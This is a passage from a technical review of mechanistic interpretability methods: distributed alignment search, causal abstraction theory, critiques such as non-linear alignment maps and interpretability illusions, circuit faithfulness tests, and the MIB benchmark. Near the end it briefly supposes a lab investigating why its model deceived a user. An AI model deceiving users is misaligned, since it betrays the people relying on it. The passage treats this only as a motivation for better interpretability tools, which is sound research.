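It does have one, but it is a direction rather than a neuron. The pair of activations equals a × (1, 1) + b × (1, −1), so a determines how far the state lies along (1, 1), and b determines how far it lies along (1, −1). Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes each variable a coordinate of its own, apart from a constant factor:

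1. Rotate both states. The base becomes (1.41, −2.83) and the source becomes (5.66, −7.07).
2. Replace the base's first coordinate with the source's, which gives (5.66, −2.83).
3. Rotate back, which gives (6, 2).

Now a is 4, as in the source, and b is still 2.

### Learning the rotation

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds one by gradient descent. The rotation is an orthogonal matrix R, which changes the axes without changing any lengths or angles. A swap then takes this form:

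patched activation = R⁻¹(R × base activation, with the chosen coordinates taken from R × source activation)

The researcher chooses a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable, then trains R:

1. Draw a base input and a source input, and use the algorithm to calculate the output after the swap.
2. Make the matching swap in the network, using the current R.
3. Measure how far the network's output is from the algorithm's prediction, using cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.
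4. Adjust R slightly to reduce this loss, and repeat with new inputs.

DAS trains only the rotation and keeps the network's weights frozen. Geiger and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of loss to train the networks themselves to follow a chosen algorithm.

They illustrate why this matters with a tiny network that outputs true only when both inputs are true. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If a researcher copies the first neuron from a run on (true, true) into a run on (false, true), the algorithm predicts true but the network outputs false. Undoing the rotation before the swap gives the predicted answer every time. The network did follow the algorithm, but the first test failed because of the choice of axes.

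### Equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network trained to compare two pairs of objects. The answer is true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

In the first layer, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00, compared with about 0.50 for guessing. A search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60. The alignment to individual neurons closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73, so the neuron search had missed better options, probably because it tried only blocks of neighbouring neurons. The researchers reported the best of three runs and measured the scores on the data used to train the rotation, so the scores may be slightly too high.

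The researchers also checked whether the network had merely stored the objects. They trained a second rotation inside the part that represented "the first pair matches" to look for the first object's identity. The IIA was about 0.51, no better than chance. The network seems to have kept the fact that the two objects matched and discarded their identities.

The second test used BERT, a language model from Google, which the researchers had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car", and some contained a negation, which reverses the answer. DAS found a perfect alignment in layer 9 with an algorithm that has one variable for the relation between the two words and another for negation. The closest alignment to individual neurons scored 0.51. (The paper gives identical search results for both tasks, which is probably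 a copying error, so the search is not a useful comparison here.)

This time, the second rotation almost perfectly split the part that seemed to represent the relation between the words into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT had apparently stored the two words side by side. An IIA of 1.00 was therefore not enough to establish what the activations represented, and the researchers learned this only because they tested a more detailed hypothesis.

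Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks, whose weights are random. In small networks it did no better than chance, but the IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large random network has many directions to search. They took these results as reassurance that DAS cannot build new behaviour from random structure, though the rise also showed that a high IIA is easier to reach in a large network.

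### Price tags in Alpaca

With DAS, researchers still had to guess how many coordinates each variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns this number together with the rotation. Each variable gets a block of coordinates with adjustable edges. The edges are soft at first, so a coordinate can be partly swapped, and they sharpen during training until each coordinate is either fully inside the block or fully outside it.

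Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers had made by training Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. They prompted Alpaca to say yes if an item's price fell between two amounts, and no otherwise. Alpaca got this right 85% of the time. They tested four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly.

| Proposed algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
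|---|---|---|
| Check the price against the lower limit, then finish in one step | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Check it against each limit separately, then combine the answers | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Measure its distance from the midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Pass on the whole range as one variable | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two algorithms fit far better than the others. Their IIA was at or above Alpaca's own accuracy, which can happen when a swap moves the model into a better state than it would have reached without the swap. Each variable took up only 5% to 10% of the coordinates. The results of the checks appeared around layer 10, just after the model had processed the price, and later at the final token, where the model produces its answer.

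These are the best scores over many layers and token positions, so the transfer tests are more convincing than the scores. A rotation learned for prices between $5.49 and $8.49 worked equally well for prices between $2.51 and $5.51, with an IIA of 0.95. Irrelevant text at the start of the prompt lowered the IIA only to 0.83, about the same as Alpaca's accuracy on those prompts. Asking for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no also lowered it only to 0.83.

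In response to reviewers, Wu and colleagues repeated the search on a LLaMA model with random weights. Some alignments reached an IIA of 69%, close to the 66% expected from always giving the most common answer, but IIA fell to 0% in the transfer tests. They could also find directions that made the random model output "dog" or "give". Someone who saw only the training score could have mistaken these chance results for real structure in the model.

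On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, the IIA for checking both limits was still 0.71. Wu and colleagues think the model may be using the same procedure on these prompts and narrowly missing the right output. They also warn that a failed search doesn't prove a variable is missing, since the model might represent it non-linearly or follow an algorithm nobody thought to test.

### One theory for many methods

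The journal version of *Causal Abstraction*, published in 2025, generalized the theory behind these experiments. In the older theory, an intervention replaced a variable's mechanism completely, so it could not isolate a quantity spread over several neurons. The journal version also allows interventions that transform the old mechanism into a new one, including the rotated swaps in DAS. Geiger and colleagues then describe most of the field's methods in the same terms.

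| Method | Description in terms of causal abstraction |
|---|---|
| Causal mediation analysis | A three-variable chain from input to component to output |
| Ablation, circuit tests and causal scrubbing | An output that depends on the input and on a switch for the intervention |
| Activation patching and path patching | Interchange interventions on components or on the connections between them |
| DAS, linear probes and sparse autoencoders | A translation of the activations into new coordinates |
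| Steering | An intervention whose values need not come from any real input |

A component carries the whole effect of the input exactly when its indirect effect equals the total effect, and then the three-variable chain from input to component to output is a correct abstraction of the network. A sparse autoencoder would be an exact translation if it reconstructed the activations perfectly, but it never does, so any abstraction based on its features is approximate.

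The theory also separates steering from explanation. If swapping a variable between real inputs works as predicted, the researcher can control the model through that variable, but the reverse doesn't follow. For example, some activations might have the same value on every possible input. Steering them to new values could change the output, but swapping them between inputs would change nothing, so they could not explain how the model responds to different inputs.

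Integrated gradients, which Hanna and colleagues used to improve attribution patching, are also closely related to swaps. If the method starts from another input's activations, its estimates in principle add up exactly to the effect of the swap, although running the swap directly takes less computation.

In several rows of the table, the simple model contains almost no algorithm. In the second row, for example, the switch records that someone removed a component, and Geiger and colleagues note that ablation doesn't reveal how a model uses a concept. A shared language makes it easier to see how methods differ, but one study that counts as causal abstraction may explain much more than another.

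### A different algorithm for different inputs

An IIA of 70% might mean that the algorithm is right most of the time, or that it is misleading throughout and matches by luck. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) look for the inputs on which each algorithm works.

They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. DAS could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In between, several partial sums had middling IIA. The highest was for x + y, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has access to x, but not z, when it processes y. The algorithm "add two numbers, then add a third" therefore partly described these layers, as did the alternative algorithms.

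Pîslar and colleagues divide the inputs among several algorithms. They test each algorithm on every pair of inputs, swapping in both directions. They then pick the algorithm that covers the largest set of inputs while keeping the IIA above a chosen threshold, remove those inputs, and repeat the search on the rest. Any leftover inputs go to a trivial model whose only variable is the final answer. That model is always right but explains nothing. The strength of a combined hypothesis is the share of inputs that the other algorithms cover:

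strength = 1 − (inputs left to the trivial model / all inputs)

Raising the threshold usually lowers the strength, so the researcher has to choose between a hypothesis that covers more inputs and one that is more often right. Combining algorithms reduced this tradeoff. GPT-2 Small also learned a logic task with 64 possible inputs. At an IIA of 100%, single algorithms could cover at most about half of these inputs, while two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%. At a threshold of 80%, single and combined algorithms could each cover every input.

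Because the method assigns inputs to algorithms by how well each algorithm fits, the resulting groups may not follow any rule that a person could state in advance. A combination of algorithms would be more convincing if someone could predict which one GPT-2 will use on a new input.

### Any algorithm can fit any network

DAS uses rotations, so it can find only variables that lie in linear subspaces, which are flat slices through the space of activations. Geiger and colleagues did not want to build this restriction into their theory. They point to simple recurrent networks that store sequences in non-linear "onion" representations, which a rotation would miss. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show what happens without the restriction. They prove that, under five assumptions, some alignment map makes any algorithm a perfect match for any network:

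1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input leaves different activations, a powerful enough map can identify the input and calculate any variable the algorithm needs. After a swap, the inverse map can pick activations that produce whatever output the algorithm predicts, so the network matches the algorithm perfectly even though the map did the computing.

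The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second. The third can fail in theory, because some models can never rank certain words first, whatever their activations, but this seems rare in practice.

The theorem only shows that such maps exist, so the researchers also tested whether training could find them. They replaced the rotation with an invertible neural network. On the task with pairs of objects, rotations reproduced the original result, with the equality variables easy to find in the first layer and much harder to find in the third. With the more flexible map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the variables no longer appeared to be in a particular layer. This map reached an IIA of over 80% even on a network with random weights.

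The researchers then tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the choice between two names, which Redwood had studied in GPT-2. Their algorithm has one variable for the order of the names, which determines the name that should come next. With the flexible map, the IIA was 100% for models with random weights. It was also high for the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task, so the fifth assumption wasn't needed in practice.

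A model that cannot do the task can still score 100% because IIA is computed only from outputs after swaps. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out and the model fails as usual. After a swap, the inverse map can produce activations that happen to make the model output the right name.

On the pairs task, Sutter and colleagues could not train a map that aligned the network with an algorithm that copies the first object, although the theorem implies that such a map exists. They suspect that the map they used was too small.

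### Replies to the dilemma

The easiest reply is to allow only rotations. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA for a linear map rose during training along with the model's own accuracy, while a large non-linear map scored almost perfectly from the start. This suggests that the linear map was measuring something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the map itself may have learned part of the task. Allowing only rotations would also miss variables that a model represents non-linearly.

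A better reply, at least in practice, is to test whether the alignment works in new situations. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low. An ordinary held-out test would not have revealed this, because their maps did generalise to new prompts of the same kind. The random LLaMA model had failed in the same way two years earlier, when its alignments fell to 0% on changed prompts while Alpaca's still worked. The theorem is therefore a small problem for the Alpaca result, which used a linear map and passed the transfer tests, and a bigger one for any study that reports only a high IIA.

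Sutter and colleagues compare their dilemma with an older debate about probes. A complex enough probe can also learn a task by itself, and researchers proposed ways to penalise complexity without settling on one. Causal abstraction was supposed to avoid this problem by using interventions, but a learned alignment is itself a trained model, so some of the old difficulty has come back. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that even linear subspaces can give misleading results when a patch creates unnatural activations.

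### What a high IIA entitles a researcher to claim

Joshi and colleagues approach the same problem through Pearl's causal ladder, which ranks claims by the evidence they need. The first rung covers correlations, the second covers the average effects of interventions, and the third covers claims about what would have happened on one particular input. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one.

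Patching results belong on the second rung, and so does an IIA, since it is an average over many swaps. The statement that Alpaca checks a price against two limits sounds stronger because it suggests a unique mechanism. Wu and colleagues wrote that an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one.

Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. In DAS, for example, if a variable occupies a two-dimensional subspace, rotating the axes inside that subspace changes neither the swap nor the IIA. The experiment can therefore identify the subspace but doesn't give either axis a meaning. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right subspace, while editing one piece of knowledge requires finding its individual elements.

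Joshi and colleagues also reply to Nanda and others, who argued in 2025 that researchers should choose practical test tasks and judge methods by their results. They say success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work there and fail elsewhere. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which did well on their training distribution and failed on new data. The two positions are closer than they sound, since a practical test on sufficiently different data would expose the same failure. But the causal approach can help a researcher decide which differences to test, and the experiments on Alpaca and Pythia show how much that choice matters.

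### Who has used DAS

*Causal Abstraction* lists nine papers that used DAS from 2023 to 2025, including the two that introduced the original and Boundless versions. Geiger or Potts co-wrote at least four of them. Pyvene, a free software library from Stanford, helped others use the method too, including Sutter and colleagues at ETH Zürich and EPFL, and Pîslar and Magliacane at the University of Amsterdam.

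Companies mostly provided funding and models. Meta AI and Amazon helped fund the original DAS research, together with Open Philanthropy and Stanford. Google, OpenAI and Meta had built the language models, but outside researchers ran the experiments. None of these studies shows a lab's staff using DAS on their own model. The clearest personal link is the paper on misleading subspaces by Makelov and colleagues, including Geiger and Nanda. Nanda works at Google DeepMind, but the paper is not evidence that the company uses DAS.

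DAS is harder to use than patching. A researcher can patch every head in a model without knowing what any of them computes, but to use DAS they must propose an algorithm and find inputs for which it predicts the result of each swap. This is easy for price ranges and much harder for something like deception. The rotation can also be large. In Alpaca it had 16.8 million entries for each place tested, although a researcher who fixes the number of coordinates in advance needs to learn only that many directions. These difficulties would give labs a reason to prefer simpler methods, whatever they think of the theory.

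Part of DAS has also travelled in another form. Wu, Geiger and others turned the rotated swap into representation finetuning, which adapts a model to a new task by training small edits to a few of its activations while its weights stay frozen. If h is the activation and R contains only the chosen directions, the two operations are:

DAS: new h = h + Rᵀ(R × source activation − R × h)

Representation finetuning: new h = h + Rᵀ(learned target − R × h)

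DAS takes the new value from a run on another input, so the result tests a hypothesis about what the model computes. Representation finetuning learns whatever value improves performance, without a hypothesized algorithm to predict the outcome. A lab that adopted representation finetuning would be using the mathematics of DAS without the causal test, and that would not count as using DAS, even in altered form. The same standard applies to start-ups such as Goodfire, which could bring causal abstraction into industry. The papers discussed here don't show whether they have.

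## Controlled experiments: how far the methods' answers can be trusted

If labs chose methods for their accuracy, the methods they use most should do best in controlled tests. Since 2023, several groups, mostly at universities and nonprofits, have run such tests on open models with at most 8 billion parameters.

### Noise, probabilities and windows

The choice of corrupted input strongly affected the results. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, they corrupted the prompts either by adding random noise to the subject's vectors, as Meng and colleagues had done, or by swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. With noise, the effects rose to a clear peak around layer 16, in line with the claim that middle MLPs retrieve facts, but the peak hardly stood out when subjects were swapped. Across the settings they tried,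 the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

Noise seems to damage the mechanisms that a patch relies on. When GPT-2 Small chooses between two names, its name mover heads normally give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. With noise, they give 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers. This brought back the whole logit difference with swapped names (a score of 1.04) but only about half with noise (0.49), so a researcher using noise would have underrated those heads. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did, so noise doesn't always exaggerate peaks.

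Zhang and Nanda detected both heads that push against the correct name when they measured the logit difference, but only one when they measured probability. With swapped names, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that, whereas logits have no lower limit. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here required a drop of 0.027. Patching the other head lowered the probability by 0.022.

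Meng and colleagues had also restored several neighbouring MLPs at once. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring 3, 5 or 10 layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The peak for single layers was fairly weak. The larger effect may be real, because several layers may do one job together, but it describes the whole group and can't be credited to the middle layer.

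Even the choice of which word to change affected the results. Zhang and Nanda found at most one of the three name movers when they changed the second "John", but found all three with almost every technique when they changed the two earlier names.

These experiments were probably one reason why researchers had largely abandoned noise by 2024.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied the same problem for whole circuits. Joseph Miller was at the nonprofit FAR AI, and the other two were independent. They list six choices that a researcher makes when testing a circuit:

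- how finely to divide the model
- whether to intervene on components, connections or whole paths
- what to put in place of the original activations
- whether to do this at every token
- whether to destroy the correct answer or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, including those by Vig, Meng, Wang and Conmy, and no two had made the same six choices.

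Miller and colleagues reran the test that had given Wang and colleagues' circuit a score of 87%, but made other reasonable choices about how to run it. The score rose when they cut connections instead of heads. It fell when they used activations from one other prompt instead of an average, and when they intervened at every token. Depending on the combination of choices, scores ranged from below 0%, which means the circuit favoured the wrong name, to above 100%. The combination closest to Wang and colleagues' own hypothesis had a median score well above 100%.

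The order of the arithmetic matters too. Suppose that the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. (These numbers are invented.)

average first, then divide: (3 + 1) / (4 + 0.5) = 89%

divide first, then average: (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%

Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives the lower score on their data as well.

Scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt when Miller and colleagues kept the method fixed. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. This seems a more serious problem than the differences between methods. A circuit responsible for the model's behaviour should reproduce it on nearly every prompt, and large errors in both directions can still average out to 87%.

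The search algorithm ACDC scored poorly on two tiny transformers when it used corrupted activations, which are swapped in from other prompts. Miller and colleagues traced the poor scores to the answer key. One of the transformers calculates what share of the letters so far are x's, so it needs to know each letter's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so swapping activations leaves this information intact, and the connection that carries it appears unnecessary. Setting activations to zero destroys the information. The answer key included that connection, so it suited only the zero method. With a key that matched the swaps, all three search algorithms they tried scored perfectly.

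They conclude that the type of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with zeros suits a study that includes whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name at all, while replacing them with averages is better for studying only how it picks the right name.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned common claims about circuits into three statistical tests. The researchers were at Columbia University, the University of Michigan and FAR AI.

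- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other.
- **Independence:** once the researcher knocks out the circuit, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing a connection from a random path that the researchers had added to the circuit.

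They applied the tests to six circuits, two of which came from models that people had compiled from known programs.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
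| Later year, GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit, and about half from its circuit for choosing a later year, with little effect on how well the circuits matched the model. But both circuits matched the model more closely than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections did.

Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it. A circuit passes when the data don't reveal a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real one.

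They also found that knocking out a circuit can be a misleading test, since a large drop in performance doesn't prove that the circuit is good. When they replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt, knocking out either of the GPT-2 circuits had more effect than knocking out the entire model. Replacing every activation makes the model behave as it normally would on the corrupted prompt, whereas replacing only some of them mixes activations from two prompts.

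Li and Subramani, who were at Carnegie Mellon and Northeastern, measured how far circuits recur across prompts and differ between tasks, using five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They selected the top 10% of components for each of 1,000 prompts per task, then kept the components selected for at least half of the prompts. The table gives the median share of a single prompt's circuit that these recurring components covered. It also shows how much more accuracy a model lost on a task when they removed that task's circuit than when they removed another task's.

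| Units and method | Share that recurs | Extra accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Addition was an exception. The model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks when the heads and MLPs that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit were removed.

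In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. One of the three shared heads mostly attended to the token that opens every text. Li and Subramani suggest that these components may do general work that every task needs. The overlap would then reflect the model rather than a flaw in the method, but a list of important heads and MLPs would still reveal little about what is special to a task. Sparse autoencoder features did not solve this problem in Gemma 2 2B, where their results were similar to those for neurons.

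### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

A patch can also create the effect that a researcher is looking for. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) how this can happen when the patch changes one direction in the activations, as in DAS. Aleksandar Makelov and Georg Lange were at SERI MATS, an AI safety training programme.

They illustrate it with a network that copies its input x to its output:

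hidden values = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first value + 2 × second value + 1 × third value

The third value carries the input to the output. The first changes with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant because it is always 0. Suppose a researcher patches from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1.

| What the researcher patches | Hidden values | Output |
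|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction (1, 1, 0) combines the first two values equally. The two runs differ along it only because their first values differ, but the patch spreads the difference over both values and raises each by 2. This activates the second value, which adds 4 to the output. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the network stores its input along this direction.

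Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. They used DAS to find a direction for the position of the repeated name, once in the layer 8 MLP and once in the residual stream just after it. Wang and colleagues had found that MLPs contribute little at this point in the circuit. The table shows how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong name in the model's output scores. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name scores higher on average.

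| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations at that site | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Swapping activations along the direction in the MLP had a large effect, even though swapping all the MLP's activations did not. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check. This problem can easily arise in an MLP. This one's output weights, for example, ignore at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions.

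Makelov and colleagues also showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight change ROME makes. ROME may therefore be able to change a fact by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store it. This would help explain why Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing did not predict where edits would work.

### The reply from the inventors of DAS

Geiger, who was not an author of that paper, co-wrote *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* with colleagues at Stanford (Wu et al., 2024). They object to the word "illusion" and argue that activations naturally vary along disconnected directions, so a correct direction will usually include some of that variation. They applied the check to the toy network's third value, which carries the input. The part of this direction that the output weights use is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and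 a patch with that vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the check would reject the correct answer.

This result depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the vector's line, which amounts to stretching the vector to length 1. The output is then 5, so the third value passes. (Wu and colleagues say that stretching would make the problem worse, but in this network it removes the problem.) The misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also passes, because a network with a single output has only one direction that its output weights use. The toy network therefore can't show whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between the misleading and correct directions artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden values can make the misleading direction take the place of the correct one. They think this reinterpretation is much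 less plausible in GPT-2, where it would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They would call this a failure to find anything, since DAS had reached about 85% on Alpaca even in hard transfer tests. They argue that the 46.7% figure can mislead, because a patch that lowers a name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the model's preference with no visible effect. But GPT-2's average logit difference makes the correct name about 33 times as likely as the other, so nearly halving that difference is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues add that three components with this effect would together flip the answer.

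Their criticism of the factual recall experiments is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only return the second answer, and would probably fail on other facts.

Both groups agree on where the model represents the name position. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, DAS reached an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues also consider the residual stream a safer place to patch. Much of the dispute is therefore about what to call a direction that works for an unexpected reason, but that reason matters to a researcher who wants to know how the model normally works.

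### Activations the model never produces

No real input could have produced the patched state (3, 2, 1) in the toy network, because real inputs always make the second value 0. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied how often interventions create such states in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. All four researchers were at Stanford, and one of them, Christopher Potts, had helped invent DAS.

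Simple geometry suggests that interventions often produce activations outside the natural distribution. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues found similar shifts in real models when they used Boundless DAS, when they replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and when they added the average difference between two groups of activations.

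A shift is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. For example, if later layers depend only on a value's sign, changing its size has no effect. To show a harmful shift, Grant and colleagues built a network that adds up three hidden units and assigns an input to class A if the total is above 0. Each class contains two inputs. They then tried to turn class B inputs into class A by adding the average difference between the classes.

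| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patched inputs end up in class A, so the experiment appears to succeed, but the first gets there through unit 3, which none of the natural inputs activates. In an extended version of the network, the same patch gives class A in some contexts and an unrelated third class in others. A researcher who tested only the first kind of context would miss the third class.

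Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on what the patch is used to claim. The patch shows that adding this difference can change the network's answer, but not that the network normally recognises class A that way.

They propose an extra penalty when training DAS. If a patch should give one variable the value u and another the value w, they average natural activations in which the variables have those values. The penalty grows as the patched activation moves away from this average:

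total loss = DAS loss + ε × penalty

In a repeat of the Boundless DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, a small ε reduced the shift without lowering IIA. In a small synthetic task, training with only the penalty cut the average shift from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 0.99. The resulting directions also worked better on classes left out of training.

This penalty is a partial remedy. Smaller shifts can still activate hidden pathways, and the penalty doesn't distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. It also can't help with ordinary patching of heads or layers, because that involves no training.

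### A common benchmark

Researchers had usually tested each new method on tasks they chose themselves, which made the results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests methods on the same models and prompts and scores them the same way. Its 23 authors included researchers at Boston University, the Technion, Northeastern University and the nonprofit Ai2. None listed a frontier lab as an affiliation, although OpenAI and Google had helped fund some of them.

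The main tasks are choosing a name, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

In the first track, which covers circuits, each method ranks a model's connections or components by importance, and the benchmark tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it. One of its two scores is the average gap between the circuit's behaviour and the model's, so 0 is perfect. A dash means the method took too much time or memory.

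| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Names, Llama | Colours, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.20 |
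| Information flow, no interventions | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall. Surprisingly, exact patching did much worse than its approximations on Qwen. This may be partly because exact patching is so slow that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer prompts for it. Exact patching also measures each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once, but the approximations share this weakness, so it can't fully explain the gap. Researchers who chose the faster methods to save computing time seem to have lost little accuracy.

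The scoring also favours methods that find circuits by patching in activations from paired prompts over those that use averages, because the benchmark tests every circuit with the same kind of patch.

In the second track, researchers propose a variable, such as the position of the correct answer, and test how well a method locates it in the activations. The table shows IIA averaged over layers. The question about a city's continent comes from an older benchmark that Mueller and colleagues included in this track.

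| Method | Answer position, Gemma | City's continent, Gemma | Carried digit, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76% | 75% | 54% |
| Selected neurons | 63% | 66% | 47% |
| Selected SAE features | 54% | 64% | 38% |
| Whole activation vector | 43% | 48% | 35% |

DAS was generally the best method, and SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. DAS had an advantage because its directions were fitted to the proposed variable, while the researchers could only choose among existing SAE features. This doesn't explain why the features did no better than neurons, since the researchers could only choose among existing neurons too.

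No method found convincing evidence of a carried digit, and the results on Gemma were at chance. The models may add numbers without carrying, or they may represent the carried digit in a non-linear way that these methods can't detect.

Other teams later submitted their own methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using non-linear functions brought substantial improvements in the second track. These gains need careful checking, given Sutter and colleagues' proof about flexible maps. The benchmark offers some protection, at least on the name task, where the hidden test set contains names absent from the public data.

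### What a benchmark score is worth to a lab

Accuracy partly explains which methods researchers adopted. The experiments with noise supported a change already under way, and Li and Subramani chose one of the benchmark's best circuit methods for their study. But speed mattered as much as accuracy in Google DeepMind's own tests of AtP\*.

Accuracy can't explain why labs invested in sparse autoencoders and published so little with DAS. Mueller and colleagues took their features for Gemma from Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind released in 2024, before the benchmark existed. Having the benchmark results earlier might not have changed the decision to build them, because a sparse autoencoder, unlike DAS, produces a list of features that someone can search without knowing what to look for. The benchmark scores methods on how well they recover a known variable, so discovering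 an unexpected one doesn't raise the score.

A lab that wants to know why its model deceived a user may not have a second prompt that differs in only one detail. The behaviour may also unfold over thousands of tokens, whereas these benchmarks mostly score a single short answer. The benchmark's second track also discards prompts that the model answers wrongly, although labs often investigate a model because it failed.

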